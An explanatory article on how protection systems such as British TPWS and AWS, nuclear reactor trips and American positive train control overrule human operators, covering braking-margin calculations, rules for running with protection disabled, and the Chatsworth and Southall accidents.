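# When automation should override humans: train protection, reactor trips and disabled safeguards

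## Protection systems and who may overrule whom

A protection system is equipment, separate from the equipment that runs the process, that detects a dangerous condition and acts to end it. In Britain, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes a train if its driver misses a red signal. The *AWS and TPWS Handbook* (2015), which the Rail Safety and Standards Board issues to drivers and signallers, describes this equipment. Loops between the rails give off an electromagnetic field whenever the signal is red, and when a receiver under the train detects the field, the brakes come on automatically. On trains with the standard control panel, they stay on for 60 seconds. TPWS is meant to stop the train before the point further on where it could hit another one, but it cannot keep the train from passing the red signal. Engineers call a brake application of this kind, which the driver triggers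 by not slowing in time, a penalty brake.

Nuclear reactors have a similar protection system. When a reading passes a set limit, a reactor trip, or scram, rapidly inserts the control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction, whatever the operators intended. Both systems overrule the human, meaning that they act against what the person at the controls is doing or has ordered. People can also override the machine by stopping, reversing or bypassing its actions. Final authority belongs to the side whose decision takes effect when the two disagree, and designers have assigned it differently in trains, reactors, aircraft and cars.

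### Protection, control and warning

A control system keeps a process within its normal range, such as by holding the water in a reactor at the right level or a car at a steady speed. A protection system acts only when something goes wrong. *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, compares protection to the net under a tightrope walker, who can carry on as before if the net is removed. The comparison also provides a test for doubtful cases. If normal operation would continue without a piece of equipment, it is probably protection. This is also why protection can be missing for a long time before anyone notices.

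A device such as an alarm can belong to either the control system or a safety system. An alarm is part of the control system if it sounds while a reading is still in its expected range, so that an operator can adjust something. If it sounds because the reading has left that range and the operator must act to prevent an accident, ONR counts the alarm and the operator together as a safety system. ONR prefers automatic equipment for that job wherever possible, because a company running a plant that relies on people must show that they will still respond reliably decades later.

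Designers keep protection separate from control because a single fault in a shared circuit can both create the danger and disable the defence against it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996) summarises the American rules, which require a fully adequate protection system to remain after any control component fails. When protection and control must share a pump or a valve, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises in its design guide for reactor instruments that the protection system's commands take priority.

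A warning detects danger much as a protection system does, but it leaves the response to a person, who has to notice the warning, believe it and have time to act. To limit dependence on that response, the IAEA advises that operators of new reactors should not need to do anything to keep the plant within its limits during the first 30 minutes of any accident its design covers.

### Four arrangements of authority

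In the weakest arrangement, the machine only warns. The risk engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, gives two examples from aviation. The collision avoidance system TCAS works out whether a pilot should climb or descend to miss another aircraft, and gives the instruction 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. A ground proximity system, EGPWS, compares the aircraft's path with a terrain map and sounds its most urgent warning 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact. Neither can move the aircraft's controls, so the pilot keeps final authority, which is sensible if the system is wrong. But the arrangement works poorly when the person is distracted or has no time, and a collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before the crash.

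A machine can also act unless the human objects, as Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) does. AWS is older than TPWS and still works alongside it. A horn sounds in the cab, normally about 180 metres before a signal at yellow or red. If the driver doesn't press a button within two to three seconds, AWS applies the emergency brake. If the driver does press it, AWS does nothing more about that signal, even if the train never slows. The horn is the same for yellow and red, so pressing the button proves little more than that the driver was alert enough to press it.

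The engineer Thomas Sheridan drew up a well-known scale of automation with ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human. In the version that Inagaki reproduces, level 6 gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", which is close to what AWS does. Inagaki and colleagues added a level 6.5, at which the machine announces what it is about to do and then does it, so that an emergency action does not surprise the human. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the machine tells the human afterwards. They don't specify whether the human can undo the action, which matters a good deal for protection systems.

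*To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) distinguishes soft protection, where the human can override the machine's action, from hard protection, where the human cannot. Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which has brought carmakers, academics and government together since 1991, chose soft protection. Its guidelines require that a driver be able to override an assistance system while it is working. This is easy with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. But the ability to override may mean little during automatic emergency braking, which lasts only a few seconds. Inagaki thinks it unrealistic to expect a driver to judge the braking wrong and intervene in that time. The machine can therefore have final authority in practice even when the design gives it to the driver.

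Reactor trips are the clearest case of hard protection. ONR's guide states that operators should have no means of overriding the systems that shut a reactor down or keep it shut down. The IAEA wants protective actions to latch, meaning that once begun they run to completion even if the reading that triggered them returns to normal. An operator may reset the equipment only after the action is complete, by a specific and deliberate act.

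The IAEA requires the protection system to prevent operator actions that would undermine it, but also not to counteract *correct* operator actions in an accident. A relay cannot tell the two apart, so the designer has to decide years in advance which actions could ever be correct. This is fairly easy for shutdown, because operators will hardly ever need to keep a reactor running against a trip. It is harder for cooling, where ONR allows an override only if the plant's owner has shown that nothing else would avoid a worse outcome. These choices reflect an older dispute over whether humans must always keep final authority.

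### Override, bypass, isolation and degraded mode

Even hard protection works only while it is in service. People can defeat it in several ways, most of them legitimate and routine. These methods differ in how much protection they remove and for how long. ONR complains that industry names them inconsistently, so that what one plant calls a "bypass" another calls an "override".

An override applies to a single action. For example, when a signal has failed at red and the signaller authorises a driver to pass it, the driver presses a yellow button in the cab. This blocks the brake demand from the loops at that signal for about 20 seconds on most passenger trains and about 60 seconds on slower freight trains. The protection then resumes without anyone having to remember to restore it.

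A bypass blocks one protective signal or channel while the rest of the system stays in service. Reactor operators need one at every start-up because some trips limit the reactor to low power, and it can't reach full power unless operators block them at the right moment. The IAEA expects the system to check that the bypass is still appropriate. If conditions change, the system should remove the bypass, bring the plant to a state where the bypass is acceptable, or start protective action. ONR wants maintenance bypasses to have a time limit, built into the equipment where practicable.

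Isolation, or cut-out, switches off protection on one train so that it can no longer brake that train. This can happen for trivial reasons. If a train stops directly over an AWS magnet, the driver cannot cancel the warning and, if nothing else works, may have to use the full isolation switch, which the designers put out of reach of the driving seat. In cabs with the standard panel, isolating AWS also isolates TPWS, so the train loses its protection against passing a red signal. Unlike the yellow button, the switch does not reset after 20 seconds.

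When protection has already failed or the crew has isolated it, someone can order operation to continue in degraded mode, under special rules, without using an override switch. British law forbids running a train unless protection is in service on both the train and the line, according to *Train protection systems*, a summary by the rail regulator, ORR. But equipment can fail mid-journey with passengers on board, so railways need rules for what to do then. If a crew in Sydney has to isolate faulty driver safety equipment completely, RailSafe's *NTR 410 Defective equipment* requires them to tell the signaller and lets the train continue only as far as the first suitable location.

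Such rules rely on people in place of a machine, and they can fail if the driver does not report the fault, because a signaller who does not know about it cannot impose any conditions on the train. In a notice to its drivers, the British train operator MTR (2024) reported a few recent cases in which AWS and TPWS had become defective and the drivers had not told the signaller immediately.

ONR is the most wary of the four about overrides. The safety of an override depends on the operator having understood the state of the plant, and operators are most likely to misunderstand it in an emergency. ONR therefore wants any override to have an interlock, a device that blocks the action until a stated condition is met, so that nobody can use the override when it would be dangerous.

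### The safe state

Whether a machine should be able to overrule a human depends heavily on what action it can take. A safe state is a condition in which people can leave a process alone with little danger, and for a train this simply means standing still. Braking may delay passengers and block the line, but it rarely makes a situation more dangerous, and the command is always the same. Designers can even build the equipment so that a loss of power applies the brakes.

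A reactor still needs cooling after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive products of fission keep decaying in the fuel and giving off heat. Just after shutdown this heat is several per cent of full power, enough to melt the core if it isn't removed. The IAEA glossary therefore defines a reactor's safe state as one in which the chain reaction has stopped and the basic safety functions, including cooling, can be kept stable for a long time. It also defines an intermediate "controlled state", which lasts long enough for operators and equipment to reach the safe state. The American criteria require the plant to be able to remove the leftover heat using either its own power supply or the outside grid's. A trip takes seconds, but cooling may have to continue for days afterwards, and people do much of the later work.

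An aircraft in flight has no safe state, because it needs airspeed to stay up and a pilot or an automatic system must keep flying it until it is on the runway. A system that pulls the nose up to clear a hill must judge how hard to pull and when to stop, then hand back an aircraft that can still fly. If it acts on a false reading, it cannot bring the aircraft to a halt and leave it there, as brakes can with a train. This makes hard protection much riskier in the air than on rails.

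Whether a failure is safe also depends on the hazard the designer had in mind. ONR gives the example of a seat belt buckle, which manufacturers design so that its most likely failures leave it closed. That is safe in a collision, but it traps the passenger if the car then catches fire.

### Failing to act and acting without cause

RSSB's handbook lists fault codes for drivers to report, including code 16, "TPWS failed to activate", and code 17, "TPWS operated when not required". Every protection system can make both errors. Engineers who protect power grids call a low rate of missed actions *dependability* and a low rate of spurious actions *security*. Energiforsk's *Protection Interaction Between Nuclear Power Plant and External Power System* (2019) describes the two demands as partly contradictory.

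Suppose damage begins at 350 degrees and the thermometer may be wrong by up to 3 degrees either way. To be certain of acting in time, the system must trip at a reading of 347, but the true temperature might then be only 344, and the plant would shut down unnecessarily. The designer can rule out such spurious trips by raising the setting to 353, but the true temperature may then reach 356 before the system trips. Any setting in between allows some of each error. A better thermometer reduces both, as does fitting several channels and requiring some of them to agree, but with given equipment the designer can reduce one error only by increasing the other.

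The same choice arises with TPWS, which checks a train's speed with a pair of loops between the rails on the approach to many British signals. Network Rail explains that the first loop starts a timer on the train, and the brakes go on if the train reaches the second loop before a set time *T* has passed. If the loops are a distance *d* apart, the highest speed that avoids braking is *d*/*T*. Freight trains brake differently from passenger trains, so their timers run 25 per cent longer, which lowers that speed by 20 per cent. Moving the loops closer together lowers it for all trains, which would catch more drivers who have missed the signal but also stop more who were about to brake anyway.

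A spurious action is noticed immediately, but a fault that prevents a system from acting can stay hidden until a test or a real emergency exposes it. ONR regards these hidden, dangerous faults as the greatest threat to a safety function. It measures them by the probability of failure on demand, which is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 for systems in its highest class. If a dangerous condition arises once in ten years and the protection fails once in 1,000 demands, an accident will happen about once in 10,000 years. Duplicating the equipment helps less than one might expect because a single fault can disable several supposedly independent channels, which is known as common-cause failure.

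ONR and the IAEA both warn, on grounds of safety as well as output, against accepting any number of spurious actions to avoid missing a real one. Each unnecessary trip strains the equipment and forces operators to restart the plant, which is riskier than running it steadily. Staff also come under pressure to restart before anyone has found the fault, and operators who have seen many false trips may stop believing the real ones.

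## Positive train control in the United States

American railroads have to trade off missed actions against spurious ones on most of their busiest lines. Their protection system, positive train control (PTC), continually predicts where a train would stop if the brakes came on at that moment, whereas TPWS checks a train's speed only where there are loops in the track. PTC brakes the train when the predicted stopping point comes too close to a limit. Nobody can predict exactly where a heavy freight train will stop, so a system that prevented every overrun would also stop many trains whose engineers (train drivers) were about to brake anyway.

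### Chatsworth and the 2008 law

On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and collided head-on with a Union Pacific freight train on a single track. Both trains were moving at about 40 mph. The collision killed 25 people and injured more than 100. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the commuter train's engineer had been sending text messages, the last one 22 seconds before the impact, and never applied the brakes. The signals were working, but the line had no equipment that could stop a train if its engineer missed one.

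Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act within weeks. The law requires PTC from the largest freight railroads and from every operator of regular intercity or commuter passenger trains, according to the Federal Register's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2021). It covers the main lines those passenger trains use, as well as main lines that carry at least five million gross tons of traffic a year, if that traffic includes materials that are poisonous to inhale, such as chlorine. The original deadline was the end of 2015, but Congress later extended it to 2018 and, in some cases, 2020.

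The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) regulates railroad safety and certifies each system. Its *Positive Train Control Interface Design Issue* (2021) lists the four kinds of accident that PTC must prevent:

- collisions between trains
- derailments caused by excessive speed
- trains entering a work zone where crews are on the track
- trains running through a switch left in the wrong position

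In all four cases, the danger is that a train goes too far or too fast, and the railroad knows the limit in advance. PTC does nothing about a car stuck on a grade crossing, a person walking on the track, a broken rail or an overheated wheel bearing. *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress*, a paper on American accident trends, lists grade crossings among the areas where safety still lags.

### One enforcement, step by step

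A loaded freight train is running towards a red signal that its engineer has not noticed. A computer on the locomotive calculates the train's position and speed, largely from satellite signals, and looks up the position in a database of the line's gradients, curves, speed limits and signal locations. It also receives any temporary speed limits and work zones by radio, along with the train's movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point. In this example, that point is the red signal.

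The computer then predicts how far the train would travel if the penalty brake came on immediately. *Development of an Operationally Efficient PTC Braking Enforcement Algorithm for Freight Trains* (Brosseau, Moore Ede and colleagues, 2013), a study for FRA, explains that this prediction is never certain because the computer lacks much of the information it would need, and what it has may be slightly wrong. The computer therefore adds a safety margin, called the target offset, to the predicted distance. While the total is well short of the distance left to the signal, the system only shows the engineer the train's position and the end of its authority. As the difference shrinks, it warns that a penalty brake is coming. If the engineer then brakes hard enough, the predicted stopping point moves back and the computer does not intervene.

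If the engineer does nothing, the computer applies the penalty brake by letting air out of a pipe that runs the length of the train. When the pressure in the pipe falls, a valve on each car presses the brake shoes against the wheels. The fall in pressure takes time to reach the last car, and the brakes take longer still to reach full force, so a long train runs on for a while at almost its original speed. Once the train has stopped, the engineer resets the brake controls and waits for the air pressure to recover. The train can then move again, but it still has no authority to pass the signal.

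In Inagaki's terms this is hard protection, because the engineer cannot cancel the penalty braking while the train is still heading for the signal. But the engineer can weaken it by releasing the locomotive's own air brakes, which engineers routinely do during an automatic brake application and call bailing off. For most trains the algorithm allows for this by counting only the brakes on the cars. For a very short train, or locomotives running alone, counting only the car brakes would make the calculated stopping distance absurdly long, so algorithms have traditionally counted the locomotive brakes too. An engineer who bails off out of habit could then let the train run past its target. Brosseau and colleagues considered modifying locomotives to prevent a full release, but doubted that the risk justified the cost, since these trains can stop quickly by other means.

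### A worked stopping distance

A simple formula shows how the safety margin arises. For a train moving at speed *v*, the stopping distance *d* is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

where *t* is the delay before the brakes take hold and *a* is the rate at which they then slow the train. The first term is the distance the train covers during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while slowing to a stop. Real algorithms model the gradual build-up of braking along the train, whereas the formula treats all the brakes as coming on fully at the end of the delay.

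In an illustrative case, a loaded freight train is travelling at 30 mph, or 44 feet per second, on level track. After a 20-second delay, the brakes slow it by 0.64 feet per second every second. The train covers 880 feet during the delay and about 1,510 feet while slowing, for a total of about 2,390 feet, or 730 metres. This is close to the average of 2,409 feet that Brosseau and colleagues measured when they stopped a real train of 90 loaded coal cars from about this speed.

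Some of the computer's data may be slightly wrong. The brakes press no harder on a heavy train than on a light one, so a heavier train takes longer to slow down. A train also takes longer to slow down on a downhill slope, because gravity works against the brakes.

| Error in the computer's data | Actual deceleration (ft/s²) | Stopping distance (ft) | Extra distance (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 2,390 | – |
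| Train is 10% heavier | 0.58 | 2,540 | 150 |
| Brakes are 10% weaker | 0.58 | 2,560 | 170 |
| Track falls 1 foot in every 1,000 | 0.61 | 2,470 | 80 |
| All three | 0.49 | 2,850 | 460 |

To stop even the worst of these trains before the signal, the computer must start braking 2,850 feet away. A train that matches its records will then stop about 460 feet short of the signal. The errors affect only the *v*² term, so doubling the speed to 60 mph would quadruple this margin to about 1,830 feet, or a third of a mile.

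Downhill slopes make the problem much worse. On a descent of 1 per cent, gravity cancels half of this train's deceleration, and it needs about 3,900 feet to stop from 30 mph even if the computer's data are all correct. Brakes that are 10 per cent weaker than expected add about 770 feet, compared with 170 on level track. If the designer wants to give the engineer 30 seconds to respond, the warning has to come another 1,320 feet earlier, because the train covers that distance in the time.

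### How safe the braking has to be

The right size for the margin depends on how often a train may run past its target. An earlier American project had required trains to stop in time in 99.9995 per cent of enforcements, but Brosseau and colleagues found no statistical justification for that figure and calculated a new one from accident records. In 2007 and 2008, four large railroads reported 820 cases of trains exceeding their movement authority over about a billion miles of running. Such violations caused twelve accidents, or six a year.

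With PTC, an accident of this kind happens only if the engineer misses the signals, the cab display and the audible warning, and the penalty brake then fails to stop the train in time. The researchers estimated that an engineer who had missed the signals would also miss the display 40 per cent of the time, and that 20 per cent of those engineers would miss the warning too. The brakes would therefore have to act in only 8 per cent of cases. If they stopped the train too late in one of every 200 of those cases, accidents would become 2,500 times rarer, occurring about once in 417 years. The old target would have extended the interval to more than 400,000 years, but would have required much earlier braking. The researchers recommended a target of 99.5 per cent, to be shown with 99 per cent statistical confidence.

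The weakest part of this calculation is the estimate that the display and the warning would take care of 92 per cent of cases, because it comes from an analysis of only 27 accidents. An engineer who has fallen asleep or collapsed will probably miss both, so they are hardly independent. But the target holds up reasonably well without them. If neither ever helped, and the brakes still failed once in 200 times, there would be one accident in about 33 years, compared with six a year before PTC. The calculation overstates the risk somewhat by treating a train that overruns by ten feet like one that never slowed down. More importantly, it understates the risk by assuming that PTC is working on every train.

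A failure rate of one in 200 demands would be far too high for ONR's highest class of reactor protection. Railroads can tolerate it because engineers rarely miss every signal and warning, and because most trains that exceed their authority don't hit anything.

### Testing the algorithms

A railroad would need thousands of stops with real trains to observe failures this rare, and it could hardly test every combination of train, speed and slope. FRA's researchers therefore used the Monte Carlo method, in which a program simulates the same stop many times, each time with random values for the uncertain quantities. From the spread of stopping points, they could estimate how often a real train would overrun.

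Brosseau and colleagues identified 28 quantities that might affect a train's stopping distance, from air temperature to the friction of the brake shoes. They left out six that made little difference, such as wind, and estimated how much the other 22 vary in practice. For example, they and the railroads measured how far the brake pistons moved on a sample of cars and found an average of 7.58 inches, with a standard deviation of 0.8 inches. The simulated trains ranged from a single locomotive to 260 cars, on slopes of up to 2.8 per cent.

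The team checked the simulation against real trains at a test centre in Colorado. In four of five comparisons, the simulated stopping distance was within 3.4 per cent of the measured one. For a train of only ten cars it was 15 per cent too long, perhaps because one or two unusual cars matter more in a short train. Results varied little when the same stop was repeated, with a standard deviation of 10 feet across six stops by the 90-car train from 30 mph. A given train in given conditions therefore behaves predictably, and most of the uncertainty comes from factors the computer has been unable to measure.

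Better information can reduce both kinds of error, as the better thermometer does in the reactor example. The researchers wrote an algorithm that measures how quickly a pressure change travels along the train and how well the train slows when its engineer brakes, then adjusts its prediction. As a backup, they had the computer apply the emergency brake if the train isn't slowing fast enough after the penalty brake comes on. With this backup, the ordinary prediction no longer has to allow for the very worst trains, so the penalty brake can come on later.

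To measure premature braking, the researchers counted a stop as excessively short if the train stopped more than 500 feet before the target from a speed below 30 mph, or more than 1,200 feet before it from a higher speed. The initial algorithm stopped 75 per cent of trains excessively short. The final version cut this to 8 per cent, but it stopped only 98.91 per cent of trains before the target, below the goal of 99.5 per cent. The researchers said they knew how to correct the shortfall.

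They also tested an algorithm from Wabtec, which supplies I-ETMS, the PTC system on the large freight railroads. It stopped 99.66 per cent of trains in time, but 40 per cent stopped excessively short. At that stage of development, using the railroad office's own calculation of the train's braking force reduced the excessively short stops to 32 per cent, but also reduced the share of trains that stopped in time to 99.03 per cent.

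Passenger trains are shorter than freight trains and vary less in weight, although operators use them in very different ways. Dasher and Morrison (2020), in *Evaluation of PTC Braking Enforcement Algorithms for Passenger and Commuter Trains*, ran similar simulations for FRA. I-ETMS stopped 99.78 per cent of commuter trains and 99.95 per cent of other passenger trains before the target. ACSES, the other common passenger system, stopped 99.90 per cent of the one type of train tested. All three results met the freight study's standard.

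### The cost of braking too early

When PTC stops a train needlessly, the train loses the time it takes to brake, recover its air pressure and accelerate, and it may hold up the trains behind it. Engineers also change how they drive to avoid a penalty brake application. Brosseau and colleagues found that the margin could be large enough to trigger the warning before an engineer would normally begin to brake. The engineer then had to slow down early, even though nothing was wrong, and the line could carry fewer trains.

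Engineers often control a train's speed downhill with dynamic braking, which uses the locomotive's electric motors to slow the train. Older algorithms left dynamic braking out of their predictions because it might fail. They therefore predicted much longer stopping distances than the train needed, and crews sometimes had to use the air brakes when they otherwise would not have. The researchers' version included dynamic braking and relied on the emergency brake if it failed.

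Equipment faults also cause delays. Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* that PTC can significantly disrupt operations when it stops or slows trains unnecessarily. They collected fault records from four railroads and modelled the resulting delays, both to the train with the fault and to other trains. They also estimated the benefit of reducing human errors or onboard hardware faults, and of replacing a faulty lead locomotive within an hour or half an hour. The research ended in November 2021, less than a year after the final deadline for installing PTC, so it describes the early period of full operation.

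### When PTC fails on the way

A crew can cut out PTC on its own train, and American rules accept that a train may have to continue without it. *PTC system use and failures*, in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), sets the speed limits that apply when the system fails or the crew cuts it out after the train has left its first terminal.

| Other equipment on the line | Train | Maximum speed |
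|---|---|---|
| No block signals | Carrying materials poisonous to inhale | 30 mph |
| No block signals | Any other | 40 mph |
| Block signals | Carrying materials poisonous to inhale | 40 mph |
| Block signals | Other freight | 49 mph |
| Block signals | Passenger | 59 mph |
| Cab signals with automatic train control | Any | 79 mph |

Block signals tell the engineer whether the next section of track is clear. Cab signals repeat this information inside the locomotive, and automatic train control can brake the train if the engineer doesn't respond, which explains the higher speed limit. The crew must report a positive train control failure as soon as it can do so safely. If the fault is in the train's equipment, the train may go no further than the next place the railroad has designated for repairing or exchanging that equipment.

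On some lines, PTC is the only means of sending instructions to the crew. On these lines, the railroad must keep the track ahead clear of other trains. Until it has done so, the train may move only at restricted speed, slowly enough to stop for anything the crew can see.

The lower speeds reduce the harm an accident would do. A passenger train at 59 mph has 44 per cent less kinetic energy than one at 79 mph. But on a line with ordinary signals, safety for the rest of the trip depends on the engineer seeing and obeying every signal, as it did at Chatsworth, where a collision at much lower speeds killed 25 people. The American rule at least slows the train and limits how far it can go, whereas at Southall in 1997 a British express ran at full speed with its warning system switched off.

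The rules are less clear about failures that begin before departure or affect a whole line. A temporary exception let a train leave its terminal under the same speed limits if its PTC would not start, and let railroads switch the system off for repairs. The exception expired at the end of 2022, two years after the deadline for installing PTC. In *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024), the Federal Railroad Administration acknowledged that its regulations did not deal adequately with temporary situations in which PTC is not enabled, and proposed changes. In July 2026, the failure rule in force still contained only the expired exception for these cases.

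A railroad that wants to temporarily disable a certified system, or make certain changes to it, must first get approval from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). According to the FRA, two Florida railroads, Brightline and Florida East Coast, each submitted such a request in December 2025. Requiring approval in advance takes the decision away from a crew or dispatcher under pressure to keep trains moving, but it helps little with a fault that appears without warning.

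### The brake valve that blocked enforcement

In 2021, FRA discovered that crews on some locomotives could defeat PTC without cutting it out. On 27 May, during a test of ACSES on a freight train, an FRA specialist watched an engineer exceed the speed limit and then close the pilot valve before the penalty braking began. Closing this valve, which is part of the engineer's brake control, prevented the PTC equipment from applying the train's brakes. Once the train was back within the limit, the engineer reopened the valve and continued without a penalty.

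The Federal Railroad Administration reproduced the problem in July. In a test of I-ETMS, the agency sent a freight locomotive a temporary speed limit of zero, which should have stopped it, but closing the valve first prevented enforcement. Closing the valve also prevented enforcement on a passenger train with ACSES, but a penalty brake came on when the crew reopened it.

The weakness was in the connection between PTC and the brakes. Even if the computer predicted the stopping point accurately and ordered a penalty brake application at the right moment, the order would have no effect. FRA thought the problem was probably limited to older locomotives with mechanical brake controls. On these locomotives, train protection and ordinary braking shared a component, so the engineer could disable both with one valve.

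FRA told railroads to inspect the designs of all their equipped locomotives and cab cars, report the affected ones within ten days and plan a correction. It also told them to remind crews that an engineer or conductor who uses the valve to bypass enforcement can lose their certificate, and that other crew members may face fines or disqualification. FRA did not consider discipline enough. In its view, a system that a crew can defeat in this way does not comply with the regulations, even if no one ever does so.

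### Restricted speed

PTC also leaves much to the crew when it is working as designed. Trains must sometimes enter track that another train already occupies, and the railroad then orders them to run at restricted speed. *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026), from the Federal Railroad Administration, defines this as a speed at which the train can stop within half the distance the crew can see, and never more than 20 mph. In Restricted Mode, PTC usually enforces only the upper limit. It does not detect a train stopped ahead or a switch in the wrong position, so the crew alone must prevent two of the four kinds of accident that PTC is meant to prevent.

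At 20 mph, the train in the worked example would need about 1,260 feet to stop, so its crew would have to see nearly half a mile of clear track. FRA gives the example of a crew that can see only 20 car lengths ahead because of a curve, bad weather or darkness, and must therefore be able to stop within ten, or 500 feet if each car is 50 feet long. Brosseau's 90-car train took an average of 559 feet to stop from 10 mph under a penalty brake. A crew in this position could be within the speed PTC enforces and still be going more than twice as fast as is safe.

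FRA issued the advisory in September 2026 after seven collisions since February 2024 in which crews appeared to have broken the rules on restricted speed or related signals. One, in December 2025, derailed a passenger train and injured passengers and crew. In another, a moving train struck a standing one and knocked cars onto the next track, where a third train hit them. Five of the seven collisions happened at 20 mph or less, so enforcing the upper limit on restricted speed would not have prevented them. The other two happened at 27 and 30 mph.

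According to FRA, some crews had come to treat the speed enforced by PTC as the safe speed. The evidence for this is still limited, because FRA's findings are preliminary and the agency also lists distraction, poor visibility and train handling among the causes. FRA also believes that supervisors too rarely test crews on trains that follow others into occupied track, and it asked railroads to do more of these checks. It did not ask for PTC to enforce a lower limit. A fixed limit low enough for the worst curve would slow trains everywhere, and PTC cannot measure how far the crew can see.

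### Coverage and results

The Federal Railroad Administration's 2024 count put the lines that must have PTC at nearly 59,000 route miles, about two-fifths of the American network. PTC has generally governed trains on these lines since the end of 2020. Most of the remaining lines carry less traffic and no regular passenger trains.

Railroads report their systems' performance to the Federal Railroad Administration every quarter, including failures, cut-outs and enforcements. In *Repealing a Redundant Reporting Requirement* (2025), the agency dropped a separate twice-yearly report that covered the same information. Failures and cut-outs show fairly directly how often trains run without protection. Enforcements are harder to interpret, because a penalty brake may have prevented a collision or merely stopped a train whose engineer was about to brake. The estimates in the 2013 study imply that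 the second kind could easily be more common. The four railroads had about 410 violations of authority a year, and if engineers missed both the display and the warning in 8 per cent of them, the system would have had to brake in only about 33 a year.

Accident statistics do not show clearly how much PTC has achieved. *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* credits it with helping to reduce the most catastrophic accidents, and reports that the rate of train accidents per mile has fallen by 31 per cent since 2005. But PTC was not in general use for much of that period, and the rate includes many accidents it was not designed to prevent. Head-on collisions like Chatsworth were already so rare that measuring the change in their frequency will take many years.

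### The Canadian debate

Canada has no equivalent of the 2008 law. On most of its main lines, no automatic system will stop a train if its crew misses a signal. In 2012, a passenger train derailed at Burlington, Ontario, after taking a 15 mph crossover at 67 mph, and three railway employees in the locomotive died. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada called for "fail-safe" train controls the following year, and in 2022, after two freight trains collided in Manitoba, it urged the government to speed up their introduction.

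Canada's Transportation Safety Board called again for positive train control in June 2026 after a near-collision involving GO Transit, the Toronto-area commuter railway, Progressive Railroading reported in *Canada board continues push for PTC following near-collision*. The board's annual review of its recommendations also covered the subject, according to Progressive Railroading's July article *Canada TSB issues annual safety recommendation assessment*.

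The board argues that rules, training and signals all depend on the same few people in the cab, so a single lapse can make all three fail at once. The main objection is cost, since American railroads spent more than ten billion dollars on PTC and many Canadian lines carry little traffic over very long distances. Canada's transport department has favoured "enhanced train control", in which the level of protection depends on each line's risk. This could cover the busiest routes sooner and more cheaply, but someone would have to decide which lines can do without automatic braking. The two largest Canadian railways already use PTC on their American lines.

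## Trains running with protection switched off: Southall 1997 and Santiago 2013

Most Canadian main lines lack automatic braking because nobody has paid to install it. By contrast, the express that crashed at Southall, in west London, on 19 September 1997 had two systems on board to deal with a missed signal, but both were off. The train that derailed outside Santiago de Compostela, in north-west Spain, on 24 July 2013 carried equipment that could brake it to enforce a speed limit, but its operator had disconnected the equipment a year earlier. In both cases, people other than the driver had decided hours or months beforehand that the train could run without this protection.

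### The two systems on the Southall train

The train was the 10:32 from Swansea to London Paddington, an InterCity 125 with a power car at each end and a top speed of 125 mph. Great Western Trains, a private company, had taken over the service from British Rail in 1996. A separate company, Railtrack, owned the line.

One of the two systems was AWS, which sounds a warning horn that the driver can cancel by pressing a button. At 125 mph, a train reaches the signal just over three seconds after the horn sounds.

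The other system was Automatic Train Protection (ATP). Like American PTC, it calculated when braking had to begin and applied a penalty brake that the driver could not cancel, but it got its data from equipment on the track.

After a collision at Clapham Junction killed 35 people in 1988, the public inquiry called for ATP across the network, and British Rail installed it on two routes as a trial. By the mid-1990s, British Rail had estimated that fitting the whole network would cost about £14 million for each life saved, several times what the railway normally spent to save one. The government accepted that this was too expensive. The trial equipment stayed on the Great Western line, but nobody was required to use it.

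### How the train came to run without either

The AWS in one power car had a fault that kept applying the brakes. Maintenance staff did not find and fix it, and a driver isolated the equipment so that the train could keep moving. This made no difference on the way to Swansea, because the other power car was leading and its AWS worked. The train then reversed direction to return to London, which put the cab without AWS at the front.

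ATP was off because Great Western Trains did not insist on its use. The trial equipment had a record of faults, and the company had not kept enough drivers trained to use it. Managers had come to treat ATP as an extra and AWS as the essential system, but on this journey the train was running without AWS too.

The rules on AWS were stricter for trains entering service than for trains already running. In 1978, British Rail forbade trains to enter service with AWS isolated, though it at first exempted many passenger trains on its Southern Region. When it extended the rule to some of these trains in 1980, staff sealed the isolating cock in the working position, and a driver who found it unsealed and switched off had to turn it back on and report it. But if AWS failed after a train had entered service, the rules in force in 1997 let the train continue until the operator could withdraw it without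 causing a delay or cancellation. On a busy timetable, this may not be possible until the end of the day. The rules did not require the train to run at a lower speed or have a second person in the cab.

Near Southall, a signaller had set a route for a freight train of empty wagons to cross the fast lines into a yard. The signals before the crossing showed the express the normal sequence of two yellow lights, then one, then red. The driver, Larry Harrison, passed both yellow signals without braking. He braked when he saw the red signal, but too late to avoid the freight train. Seven people died and 139 were injured.

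At a typical emergency braking rate of 0.9 metres per second every second, a train needs about 1,740 metres to stop from 125 mph. At that speed it covers the same distance in about 31 seconds, so a driver who looks away for half a minute can use up nearly all of it. American rules would limit a passenger train with its protection switched off to 59 mph on a line with ordinary signals, and from that speed it would need only about 390 metres to stop.

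### What the Southall inquiry found

John Uff, an engineer and barrister, led the public inquiry and reported in February 2000. He found that the immediate cause was Harrison's failure to respond to the two yellow signals. He also blamed Great Western Trains for failing to repair the AWS and for failing to react once a driver had isolated it. He blamed Railtrack for having no rule to prevent an express from running normally with its AWS isolated. Working ATP would have prevented the collision. The AWS horn probably would have too, but Harrison could have cancelled it without braking.

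The report's 93 recommendations included keeping ATP on the Great Western fully working and in use, and setting clear rules for what a crew and its managers must do when AWS fails. Such rules also have to address the practical difficulty of following them. If an operator has no spare train at Swansea and no plan for turning a train round, its staff will be under heavy pressure to interpret the rules as allowing them to carry on.

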